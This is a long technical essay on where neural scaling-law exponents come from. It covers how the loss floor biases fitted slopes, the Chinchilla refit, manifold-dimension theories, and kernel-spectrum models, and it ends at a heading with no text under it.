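# Where neural scaling exponents come from, and whether they survive a change of architecture or optimizer

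## What a scaling exponent is, and what it would mean for the data to fix it

Neural scaling laws are empirical patterns in how a neural network's error falls as developers increase its parameters, training data or computation. On a log-log plot of error against any one of these quantities, the measurements tend to lie close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude. The slope of that line is the scaling exponent. Developers measure it on small training runs and extend the line to predict the error of a larger run before starting it.

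How far we can extend the line to make forecasts depends on where its slope comes from. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review written for physicists, describes a leading hypothesis that the slope reflects the statistical structure of the data rather than the learning algorithm alone. If that is right, a developer could change the architecture, the learning-rate schedule, or the optimizer (the rule that turns error signals into parameter changes), and the line would shift up or down but keep its slope. The review also warns that the exponents, which set these slopes, "are not necessarily universal properties of the data".

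### The three-term law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The test loss L is the average of these losses over text outside the training set, measured in nats. At a test loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(-2), or about 14%.

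A power law is a relation of the form y = B/x^a. Taking logarithms gives log y = log B − a log x, a straight line with slope −a. The usual law for language models adds two power laws and a constant:

L(N, D) = A/N^a_N + B/D^a_D + E

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. The powers a_N and a_D are the model exponent and the data exponent, written as positive numbers. A and B are prefactors. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The loss above E is the reducible loss, and only this part follows a power law.

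*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) traces this form to Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2019. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) derives the version that became standard by splitting the loss into three parts. The first, E, is the loss that even a perfect predictor has because text is not fully predictable, and the paper identifies it with the entropy of natural text. The second is the additional loss of the best possible network with N parameters compared with the perfect predictor, which shrinks as N grows. The third is the additional loss of the trained network, after one pass over D tokens, compared with that best network. The paper assumes that this third part depends only on D, because standard convergence rates for this kind of training do not depend on the number of parameters.

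In single-pass training, each additional token also adds training time, so D in this law measures both the amount of data and the number of optimization steps. A data exponent from such a fit is therefore partly a time exponent, and a better optimizer could in principle change it even with the same kind of data.

The law also gives an exponent for total training compute C, which is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when a_N·A/N^a_N equals a_D·B/D^a_D; otherwise, changing the split between N and D could lower it. N should therefore grow as C^(a_D/(a_N + a_D)), and the reducible loss then falls as C^(−a_C), where a_C = a_N·a_D/(a_N + a_D). For example, if a_N and a_D are both 1/3, a_C is 1/6.

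Lowering the prefactor B is worth the same multiple of data at every scale. If a_D is 1/3, for example, a recipe that halves B is worth eight times more data, since 8^(1/3) = 2. A recipe that raises a_D gains more with each further factor of ten in D, which is also why a wrong slope hurts a forecast more the further the forecast reaches. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that their prefactors depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is cut into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. Nobody expects the data alone to fix A or B, so the dispute is about whether the data fix the exponents.

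### The published exponents

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu made the first broad survey of data exponents. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of the training data that spanned two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the best model size for each subset. The exponents came out between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas the theory they knew predicted 0.5 or 1.

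Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They fitted N, D and C separately, with no loss floor. For the data exponent, they trained one large model on subsets of a fixed corpus and stopped when the test loss stopped improving, so their D is the amount of distinct text, not the length of training.

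Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted the three-term law to the final losses. The law is now called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model they built using the result. Their advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data contradicted that of Kaplan and colleagues, largely because the two groups used different learning-rate schedules.

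Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not reproduce the fit. They recovered 240 of the runs from the published figure, reading each loss from the colour of its marker, and obtained a steeper data exponent and a higher loss floor. A lead author from the 2022 team then confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the error so small that the fitting routine stopped before it reached the best values.

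| Work | Exponent for | Value | Floor E in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, translation, model size grows with data | data | 0.128 | none |
| Hestness and colleagues, translation, model size fixed | data | 0.30 and 0.36 | fitted constant |
| Kaplan and colleagues | parameters; data; compute | 0.076; 0.095; 0.050 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | parameters; data | 0.34; 0.28 | 1.69 |
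| Besiroglu and colleagues | parameters; data | 0.35; 0.37 | 1.82 |

The difference between 0.28 and 0.37 is large in practice. Halving the data term takes about eleven times as many tokens at 0.28, and a little under seven times as many at 0.37. Both estimates come from the same training runs, with no change of data, architecture or optimizer.

### Why an exponent is an estimate

A training run gives the loss L, but the exponent is the slope of L − E on log-log axes, so estimating it requires a value for E, the minimum loss. No experiment measures E. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they did not know the minimum loss, since their models showed no sign of approaching it, and that it had to be above zero because language is not perfectly predictable. They left it out of their fits. Others fit E along with the exponents, which amounts to extrapolating to infinite scale from the same points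 used to estimate the slope.

Suppose the true loss is 2 + D^(−1/3), with D in arbitrary units. A researcher measures it at D = 1, 10 and 100 and gets 3.00, 2.46 and 2.22. The true floor is 2 and the true exponent is 1/3, but the researcher must infer both from these three measurements.

| Assumed E | L − E at D = 1, 10, 100 | Slope, first decade | Slope, second decade | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
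| 2.0 (true) | 1.00, 0.46, 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 1.10, 0.56, 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2.1 | 0.90, 0.36, 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| ignored | 3.00, 2.46, 2.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

If the true exponent is 0.33, setting the floor 5% too low gives 0.27 and setting it 5% too high gives 0.45. Leaving the floor out gives 0.07, about a fifth of the true value. If the true floor is E but we subtract E′, the apparent slope at loss L is the true exponent times (L − E)/(L − E′). If we subtract no floor, this factor is the reducible share of the loss, which falls as the model improves.

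A wrong floor bends the line, since the slopes of the two decades are equal only with E = 2.0. But the bend may be too small to notice. With E = 1.9, a straight line through the two end points misses the middle one by 0.025 nats, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 from one random seed to another. Telling the two floors apart takes more points and a longer range.

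The two Chinchilla fits give nearly the same losses where there are measurements, though one has a low floor and a shallow slope and the other a high floor and a steep slope. Without the model-size term, each fit is E + B/D^a_D. Using the original fit's unrounded coefficients, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in the source files of the 2022 paper, the two curves agree to within 0.001 at 10 billion tokens. They differ by 0.02 at 100 billion and by 0.08 at 10 trillion, which is far beyond any of the runs. A likelihood test very strongly favours the refit. But the standard error of 0.02 that Besiroglu and colleagues report for the data exponent assumes that the three-term form is correct, so it understates the uncertainty.

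The compute split is also uncertain. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only about 0.001 wide for the power a_D/(a_N + a_D), which governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracts 115 points from the published figure by a different method and finds an interval about 0.045 wide. Its central value, 0.50, supports the original advice to scale parameters and data together.

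Exponents fitted with a floor are not comparable to exponents fitted without one. Kaplan's exponent for parameters is 0.076 and Chinchilla's is 0.34, but most of that gap may come from the floor. With unlimited data, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted law for Chinchilla reduces to a loss of E + A/N^0.34, where E is the floor and N is the number of parameters. Between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, this loss falls from 2.46 to 2.04. A power law with no floor, fitted to those two values, has an exponent of 0.08. The two teams used different text and different tokens, so the close match to Kaplan's exponent is partly luck, but the large effect of the floor is not. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it fits the same runs both ways. With AdamW, the most common optimizer for language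 models, its compute exponent is 0.044 with no floor and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99.

The choice of formula also matters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says the additive form is easy to interpret and useful for dividing up compute, but finds that it often fits markedly worse than the alternatives and lacks theoretical support. Caballero and colleagues fit curves whose slope can change at several points, and report that these extrapolate considerably better than the three-term law. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves saw a slight curvature in the best loss attainable for a given compute, and left it for future work. Lavie and colleagues suggest that the power-law form may be an artifact of overly constrained fits. The evidence best supports the more moderate position of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, that the law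 is a local empirical model that works over a large but finite range, and that different ranges can have different slopes.

### Three claims under one phrase

"The data fix the exponent" can mean three things, and they differ a good deal in what they let a forecaster do.

The strongest version of the claim that data fix the exponent is that every learner trained on the same data gets the same one. Hestness and colleagues held something close to this in 2017. They found that, within a domain, better architectures and optimizers lowered the error without changing the slope. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) is a recent statement of this view, holding that the data exponent should be "set purely by language statistics". Taken literally, the universal claim is false, because a network that ignores its input has an exponent of zero on any data. Its defenders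 have to mean every learner that is large enough and trained well enough. They then need to define "well enough" without referring to the slope, or no counterexample could count against the claim. The tests so far are also narrower than the claim. The 2026 paper trained GPT-2-style transformers that differ in how they encode word position, which is little evidence about other kinds of architecture.

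A weaker claim is that the exponent has a ceiling that no learner can exceed, whatever the training recipe. Statisticians establish such ceilings by proving that the loss of any method in a given family must stay above a certain curve. Hoffmann and colleagues cite one for training by noisy gradient steps, where the data term can shrink no faster than 1/D^(1/2). Their own fitted exponents were below one half, and they concluded that future models and training methods should try to raise them. So the paper behind the field's best-known exponents did not treat them as facts about text. Each optimizer could still have its own exponent below the ceiling. The ceiling also holds only under its assumptions. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a regime, with far more data than parameters, in which the penalty for finite data falls as 1/D, an exponent of 1.

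The remaining possibility is that all learners in a certain class share an exponent, while learners outside the class may have another. Physicists speak of a universality class when systems that differ in detail have the same exponents. Lavie and colleagues note that, for the same data, the exponent can depend on whether the network changes its internal representation during training (feature learning) or keeps it nearly frozen, so this difference may separate two classes. If the class claim is right, the data fix one exponent per class, and the question is which changes of recipe move a learner into a different class.

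None of these claims follows just from two recipes having the same slope. The exponent of 1 that Bahri and colleagues describe is the same for every architecture and every dataset, so the data cannot determine it. Showing that the data fix an exponent requires experiments that vary the recipe on the same data, and others that vary the data under the same recipe. The answer may also differ between exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares small transformers on datasets of different entropy (roughly, how hard the next token is to predict) and finds that the fitted data exponent changes steadily with the entropy, while the parameter exponent stays near 0.5.

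The ceiling limits how well a recipe that nobody has yet scaled up could do, but it doesn't predict how well the recipe will do. That prediction requires either the universal claim or the class claim plus evidence that the recipe belongs to the class. Theory can supply the evidence if it names the property that defines the class and the recipe plainly has that property. Otherwise, developers have to measure the recipe's slope at small scale, over enough orders of magnitude to see a bend, using the same floor and formula as for the recipe they compare it with. Caballero and colleagues observe that the methods that do best at small scale often lose their lead at larger scale. Different exponents would produce that pattern, but so would failing to retune the learning rate for the larger models.

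## The dimension of the data

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible lists. If someone photographs a cup while walking around it, one number, the camera's angle, identifies each picture. The pictures lie along a curve in the 3,072-dimensional space, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. Raising and lowering the camera adds a second coordinate. Mathematicians call such a shape a manifold. It looks flat up close, and its intrinsic dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near a manifold whose d is far smaller than the number of raw inputs.

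*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that the dimension of the data manifold, d, sets the slope. It derives the model exponent, a_N = 4/d, with an argument that takes only a few lines. Kaplan's team published the exponents for language models the same year.

### From cells to an exponent

Suppose a learner must reproduce a function f over a region with d coordinates, each between 0 and 1. A crude method is to cut the region into equal cubes of side h and store one number for each. There are h^(−d) cubes, so storing N numbers means h = N^(−1/d). If f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, the stored number is wrong by at most a fixed multiple of h anywhere in its cube. The squared error therefore shrinks at least as fast as h^2 = N^(−2/d).

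A better learner stores a tilted plane in each cube. If the curvature of f is bounded, the gap between f and the best plane in a cube of side h is of order h^2. The squared error is then of order h^4, and the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Halving the side of the cubes cuts the loss sixteenfold but takes 2^d times as many cubes, which is four times as many when d is 2 and 4,096 times when d is 12.

Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that this also holds for networks that use ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such networks compute functions made of flat pieces, like the second learner. A ReLU network can have far more than N pieces, but the pieces cannot vary independently, so Sharma and Kaplan expected the network's resolution to depend on N. They also assumed that training finds the low-dimensional region by itself.

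The same power applies to the reducible loss of a language model, because for small errors this loss grows as the square of the error in the predicted probabilities.

The 4 depends on more than the data. With polynomial pieces of degree k and a loss that grows as the p-th power of the error, the same argument gives an exponent of (k + 1)p/d. The dataset can determine d and the smoothness of f, but k depends on the learner and p on the training objective.

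Bahri and colleagues made the matching argument for data. With D training examples spread over a d-dimensional region, the typical distance from a new point to its nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that fits every example and interpolates smoothly between them has a loss that falls as a power of this distance, typically the fourth, which gives a_D = 4/d. (They also obtained an exponent proportional to 1/d from the eigenvalues of a kernel.)

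### What the published exponents imply

The formula can also be used to estimate d from a measured exponent. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 gives a d of about 53, the figure that Sharma and Kaplan set out to test. An exponent of 1/3 gives 12, and the two Chinchilla fits, 0.34 and 0.35, give 12 and 11.

The lower figures, from the two Chinchilla fits, are the right ones to compare with the theory, because the formula describes the reducible loss and only those two fits included a term for the irreducible loss, E. Much of the apparent high dimension of text may therefore come from leaving out E.

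The derivation is also harder to justify when d is 53, because its claim that the error shrinks as h^2 depends on small cells. A billion is about 2^30, so a billion cells can halve only 30 of the 53 coordinates, once each, leaving the other 23 uncut. When d is 12, a billion cells divide each coordinate into five or six parts, and the argument is at least plausible.

### What no learner can beat

A much older result in statistics has the same form. A function is s-smooth if it has s bounded derivatives. Given D noisy examples, no learning method can learn every s-smooth function of d coordinates with a squared error that falls faster than D^(−2s/(2s+d)).

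To see why, suppose the target is made of small bumps, one in each cell of side h, each pointing up or down at random. Smoothness limits the height of a bump to about h^s. Each cell contains about D·h^d examples, and averaging them leaves a squared uncertainty of about 1/(D·h^d). A learner can reliably tell up from down only if the squared height, h^(2s), exceeds that uncertainty. The two are equal when h = D^(−1/(2s+d)). At that size, any learner gets the direction of a good share of the bumps wrong, so its squared error is about h^(2s) = D^(−2s/(2s+d)), which is the rate above.

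For every architecture and optimizer, there is some s-smooth target on which the data exponent is at most 2s/(2s+d), where d is the dimension of the data. With s = 2 and d = 12, this bound is 0.25.

However, the theorem's guarantee is about the hardest smooth target, and text may not be the hardest. For example, a function of nine coordinates might be a sum of three functions of three coordinates each. A learner built to find such sums only has to fit three three-dimensional functions, so it can far exceed the nine-dimensional rate. A poor learner can also fall short of that rate. The learner that stores a single number per cube has a model exponent of 2/d on functions where tilted planes would give 4/d. So the theorem limits the exponent a learner can guarantee for all smooth targets, but it neither limits nor predicts the exponent for one particular dataset.

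Noise in the data also lowers the exponent. Without noise, the nearest-neighbour argument of Bahri and colleagues gives 4/d, while the theorem gives 4/(4+d) for s = 2. The noise-free exponent is higher because each example gives the exact value of the function at that point. The next token in a text is a random draw from the probabilities that the model has to learn, so even if the geometric picture is right for language, the noisy rate is the more natural guess for its data exponent.

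### Tests where the dimension is known

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the formula on data whose dimension they could set. They fed between 2 and 19 active inputs to a "teacher" network with random weights. "Student" networks of many sizes then learned to imitate the teacher from unlimited fresh random inputs, so model size was the only limit. For each teacher, they fitted the students' model exponent a_N and separately estimated d from the students' internal activations. Across the whole range, 4/a_N was close to d for both squared error and cross-entropy. When they changed the power p in the loss, with d at about 7, the exponent followed 2p/d.

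The agreement is looser if we take d to be the number of teacher inputs instead of measuring it in the students. The number of inputs was about 5.5 times 1/a_N rather than 4 times. Sharma and Kaplan attribute this partly to random teachers that respond too simply to some inputs. When they selected the most nonlinear of 5,000 teachers, the factor fell to 4.6.

Sharma and Kaplan also trained students on the sum of three teachers, each of which took its own 3 inputs. The students had the exponent of a 3-dimensional problem, although the measured dimension of their activations was close to 9. A learner can therefore exploit structure in the target, so a correct measurement of d can still give the wrong exponent. For this reason, Sharma and Kaplan state their prediction as an inequality, a_N ≥ 4/d, with equality when the target has no special structure.

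Bahri and colleagues ran the same experiment for dataset size, using teachers with 2 to 9 inputs, and again found an exponent of 4/d. These experiments show that gradient training can produce the cell-cutting behaviour, but not whether natural data resemble a random teacher.

The evidence from real images is mixed. Sharma and Kaplan trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that 4/a_N matched the measured d quite well. The power laws were less clear on three other image sets. Bahri and colleagues measured d in the images rather than in a network's activations, and reported that its relation to the data exponent was "less clear" than in the teacher-student experiments.

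Some of their other results do point to the input data. Merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 had a strong effect on it. But the exponent also rose with the width of the network before levelling off, so the data may determine it only when the network is wide enough.

### Predictions for language models

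For text, Sharma and Kaplan used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They estimated a d above 90 from the final-layer activations for the last token of 10,000 different texts. This satisfies the inequality, since 4/90 is 0.044 and Kaplan's exponent was 0.076. Equality would have required a d of 53, and they wrote that finding equality would have been more exciting. For the Chinchilla exponents, equality would require a d near 12, about an eighth of the estimate, so the inequality gives little information about the slope.

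*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) proves that a suitable transformer can learn a function on a d-dimensional manifold at a rate that depends on d, not on the number of raw inputs. The bound on the squared error has two parts. A transformer with N parameters can approximate the target to within N^(−2s/d), and fitting those parameters from D examples adds an error of about N/D. With plentiful data only the first part matters, so a_N = 2s/d. When data are limited, the best N balances the two parts, which gives N = D^(d/(2s+d)). Substituting this into N/D gives a_D = 2s/(2s+d), the same power as in the classical limit.

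The proof covers values of s up to 1, and Havrilla and Liao set s = 1 for language as a simplifying assumption. Their predictions are therefore a_N = 2/d and a_D = 2/(2+d). The first is half of Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d, because it assumes a rougher target. This choice alone halves the dimension that we infer from a given exponent:

| Model exponent | Floor E in the fit | d if a_N = 4/d | d if a_N = 2/d |
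|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 0.076 | none | 53 | 26 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 | 1.69 | 12 | 6 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.35 | 1.82 | 11 | 6 |

To test the data exponent, Havrilla and Liao trained 125-million-parameter GPT-style models on OpenWebText (web pages), the SQL portion of The Stack (database code) and TinyStories (simple synthetic stories), varying the amount of data over three orders of magnitude. They estimated d for each collection from the final-layer activations of a model of the same size trained on all of it. The observed exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them, usually too high. TinyStories had the smallest d and the largest exponent, consistent with the formula.

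This is the closest match between dimension and exponent reported for text, but several things weaken it. The observed exponents all lie within 0.05 of one another, so an error of 0.02 is a large part of the differences the theory has to explain. Havrilla and Liao also measured the slope of the raw test loss, without subtracting a floor, and compared it with a formula for an error that falls to zero. If half of a model's loss were irreducible, an apparent slope of 0.12 would correspond to a true slope of 0.24, and the agreement would disappear. The formula for a_D also assumes that the network grows with the data, but they kept theirs at 125 million parameters.

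The predictions were less accurate for the model exponent than for the data exponent. For GPT-2, they took Kaplan's 0.076 as the observed value and used OpenWebText as a stand-in for the training text, with an estimated d of 15.56. They also evaluated Pythia, a public family of language models in many sizes, on the Pile, the text collection it was trained on. They describe the predictions as close but too low. For GPT-2, though, their formula gives 2/15.56, or 0.13, well above 0.076.

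The two formulas can also be checked without estimating d. Eliminating d gives a_D = a_N/(1 + a_N), so the data exponent should always be smaller than the model exponent. Kaplan's model exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but the measured value was 0.095. The original Chinchilla fit implies 0.25 against a measured 0.28, and the refit implies 0.26 against 0.37. The measured data exponent is higher than predicted in all three cases, and in two of them it exceeds the model exponent, which the formulas rule out. Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that data exponents tend to be slightly larger, contrary to classical expectations. The comparison isn't exact, because these fits do not define a_D along a path where N grows optimally with D, but the mismatch is a reason not to read too much into agreement on one exponent.

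### Measuring d in a trained network

Text is a sequence of symbols and has no distances until a model assigns them, so researchers estimate d from the distances between the vectors that a trained network computes for many tokens. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r of a given point grows as r^d, so the probability that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than μ times as far away as its nearest is μ^(−d). Plotting the logarithm of the fraction of points that meet this condition against log μ gives a line with slope −d.

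The method becomes more sensitive to small errors as d grows, because the median ratio between the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.07 when d is 10 and 1.007 when d is 100. Sharma and Kaplan tested it on artificial data of known dimension and found it fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions. Above that, its estimates were usually too low. They warned that the systematic errors may be much larger than the small statistical errors suggest.

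The estimates for text differ enormously:

| Work | Sample | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | one token from each of 10,000 texts, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters | above 90 |
| Sharma and Kaplan | 1,024 tokens from a single passage, same model | about 7 |
| Havrilla and Liao | 32 tokens per document of OpenWebText, 125 million parameters | about 16 |
| Havrilla and Liao | the Pile, 410 million and 12.8 billion parameters | 15.6 and 20.0 |

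Using models of nearly the same size on similar text, Sharma and Kaplan estimated d at above 90, and Havrilla and Liao at about 16. The teams sampled tokens differently, and Sharma and Kaplan looked at two to four neighbours of each point, while Havrilla and Liao looked at twenty. Larger neighbourhoods tend to give smaller estimates. Putting each team's d into its own formula gives a_N of at most 0.044 for Sharma and Kaplan and 0.13 for Havrilla and Liao, compared with the observed 0.076. Until researchers agree on a scale at which to measure d, it remains an adjustable constant in the theory.

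More recent work suggests that some of the variation does come from the text. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found a dimension of about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic writing and 10.5 for fiction and opinion, in every model they tested. If d describes the data, the ranking should hold across models in this way. If the exponent is 4/d, these dimensions give exponents of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.38, so a model should improve noticeably faster with scale on scientific prose than on fiction. They also found that, after controlling for length, a text's dimension had no correlation with entropy-based measures of its predictability. This seems to conflict with *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, which found that the data exponent changed steadily with entropy. If entropy drives the exponent and dimension is unrelated to entropy,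 dimension cannot be the whole explanation, although the two results may not be directly comparable because one study compared datasets and the other compared texts.

There is also direct evidence that d depends on the learner. In Havrilla and Liao's measurements on the Pile, the estimate was nearly 30% higher for the larger network than for the smaller one, which would lower the predicted a_N from 0.13 to 0.10. They call this fairly stable, and it may be for a quantity so hard to measure. The image results are stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, other groups using more powerful architectures had found a larger model exponent, about 0.5, and a smaller dimension, about 8, than Sharma and Kaplan found with simple networks. These values fit the formula, since 4/8 is 0.5, but both changed with the network even though the images were the same.

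Token embeddings may not lie on a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, examined the input embeddings of four open models, the vectors that represent each vocabulary item before any processing. For each token, they counted how many others lay within a growing radius. On a smooth manifold of low curvature, the logarithm of this count should rise linearly with the logarithm of the radius, with a slope equal to the dimension. In all four models, they found tokens where the slope changed abruptly, at a significance level of 0.001. The local dimension also varied widely between tokens. Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B have identical vocabularies, but their irregular tokens differed significantly, which Robinson and colleagues attribute to training.

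These are embeddings of single tokens, whereas the scaling theory concerns the final layer's representations of whole contexts, so the result does not refute 4/d. But Robinson and colleagues prove that adding context cannot remove the irregularities at every context length, and that under certain conditions they carry through to a transformer's output. If the final layer has the same patchwork, a single d is the wrong summary. Suppose half the loss comes from a region of dimension 8 and half from one of dimension 16, and each gets a fixed share of the parameters. The slope starts at 0.375, the average of 0.5 and 0.25. By the time N has grown ten-thousandfold, it has fallen to 0.27, because most of the remaining loss comes from the high-dimensional region. Extrapolating the early slope would therefore overestimate the gains from scaling.

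Sharma and Kaplan wrote that the data manifold, whose dimension is d, depends on the task and the loss as well as the dataset, and may depend on the architecture. On their account, the exponent changes with architecture only through d, and the best architectures will tend to be those that give the smallest d. The data alone therefore don't fix the exponent, since a new recipe could produce a steeper slope by learning a more compact representation. The relation a_N = 4/d stays the same across recipes. In principle, a developer could forecast the slope for an untried architecture by training one small network and measuring its d, without any scaling runs. For text, estimates of d so far range from 7 to above 90, which puts the forecast slope anywhere from 0.57 down to less than 0.05.

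## The spectrum of a kernel

Intrinsic dimension reduces a dataset to a single number. A fuller description lists all the patterns a learner could pick up from the data, ranked by how quickly it picks them up. Researchers can compute this list for a family of learners called kernel methods, and the scaling exponents follow from how fast the learning speed decreases along the list.

### Learning one direction at a time

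A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with weights that make the predictions match the training values.

Gradient descent on a neural network has a similar structure. Suppose the network's output at a training input x′ is too low by an amount e. A small training step moves the parameters along the gradient of the output at x′, by an amount proportional to e. The output at another input x then changes in proportion to e times the inner product of the output gradients at x and x′. This inner product, called the neural tangent kernel, acts as a similarity score for the two inputs. If the network is very wide and starts from suitable random weights, the gradients hardly change during training. In this lazy regime, the kernel stays nearly fixed and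 training amounts to kernel regression.

An eigenfunction of a kernel is a pattern φ that the kernel only rescales, meaning that averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over the data x′ gives λφ(x). The number λ is the eigenvalue, and the list of eigenvalues, largest first, is the spectrum. If the network's current error has the shape of φ, a training step shrinks it by a fraction proportional to λ without changing its shape. Any error is a sum of eigenfunctions, also called directions, and each part shrinks separately as e^(−λt), where t is training time. A part with eigenvalue 0.1 is mostly gone by t = 30, while a part with eigenvalue 0.001 takes until about t = 3,000.

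For example, if the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves whose eigenvalues fall as the frequency rises, so the network learns the broad shape of the target before the fine detail. Training on a finite set of examples couples the eigenfunctions and slows learning, but *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) shows that the time taken to learn each one still depends inversely on its eigenvalue.

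### From two decay rates to three exponents

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) derives exponents from this picture by assuming two power laws. The eigenvalue of the k-th direction falls as k^(−b). The target's power along the k-th direction, which is the squared error that remains if the network never learns that direction, falls as k^(−a). Both a and b are above 1, so the eigenvalues and the powers have finite sums.

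By step t, the network has learned the directions for which λt is at least about 1. Since λ = k^(−b), these are the directions up to k* = t^(1/b). The loss is the total power in all the directions beyond k*:

L ≈ Σ k^(−a) over k > k* ≈ k*^(−(a−1))/(a − 1)

Substituting k* = t^(1/b) gives a loss that falls as t^(−(a−1)/b), so the time exponent a_t is (a − 1)/b.

A network with N parameters can adjust its output in at most N independent directions. Bordelon and colleagues represent such a network by N random mixtures of the eigenfunctions of an infinitely wide one, and find that long training captures roughly the top N directions. The loss that remains falls as N^(−(a−1)), so a_N = a − 1. The same reasoning applies to D distinct examples, which supply D constraints, so a_D = a − 1 when the network trains on them to convergence. (The data and model exponents cannot exceed 2b in this model, but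 natural data rarely come near that cap.)

In single-pass training, each step uses fresh data, so only the training time t and the number of parameters N limit the loss. Compute C is proportional to N·t. Under the optimal split of compute between the two, the time-limited and parameter-limited losses shrink at the same rate, which requires t to grow as N^b. C then grows as N^(1+b), and the loss falls as C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)).

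Take a = b = 1.5. After 1,000 steps, the network has learned about 100 directions, and the remaining loss is proportional to 100^(−0.5), or 0.1. After a million steps, it has learned about 10,000 directions, and the loss is down to 0.01. A thousand times more steps cut the loss tenfold, so the time exponent is 1/3. The model exponent is 0.5, and the compute exponent is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. With a hundred times more compute, the best split is a network about 6 times larger trained for about 16 times as many steps, which reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.5.

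According to this theory, the model exponent is b times the time exponent. Since b is above 1, the loss should fall faster with parameters than with steps. We can test this on the Chinchilla runs by using their data exponent as the time exponent. The original fit has a model exponent of 0.34 and a data exponent of 0.28, which gives b = 1.2, and Bordelon and colleagues noted that this slight asymmetry agreed with their model. But the refit, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, gives b = 0.95, which is impossible for a kernel whose eigenvalues have a finite sum. Either the refit is inaccurate or language models don't behave like fixed kernels.

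### Exponents that owe nothing to the data

Bahri and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a finite dataset or a finite network raises the loss, which gives four regimes in all.

| Regime | When it applies | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-limited, data | far more examples than parameters | 1 in D |
| Variance-limited, model | network far wider than the dataset is large | 1 in width |
| Resolution-limited, data | far more parameters than examples | depends on the spectrum |
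| Resolution-limited, model | far more examples than parameters | depends on the spectrum |

In the variance-limited regimes, the extra loss comes from random scatter around the function the network learns on average. A training set of D examples gives a noisy estimate of the true loss, with a variance proportional to 1/D. The trained parameters are therefore slightly off, and because the loss is smooth, the average increase in loss is also proportional to 1/D. A random network of finite width also scatters around its infinitely wide limit, with a variance proportional to 1/width. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents of about 1 in fully connected and convolutional networks, with different activation functions, losses and image datasets. These tests used either networks of around a thousand parameters or datasets of around a hundred examples, which is far from the conditions of large language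 models.

The directions beyond k* matter in the resolution-limited regimes. Bahri and colleagues studied a linear model whose target puts random weights of equal typical size on all features. The target's power in each direction is then proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, so a = b, as in the example where both are 1.5, and the data and model exponents both equal b − 1. They confirmed the relation on features from random networks applied to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

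A single training run can move from one kind of scaling to the other. In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, the gap between a finite network and an infinitely wide one shrinks as 1/N early in training, regardless of the data, and only later as N^(−(a−1)). Two architectures compared on short runs could therefore share an exponent simply because both are still in the early phase.

### How the spectrum depends on dimension

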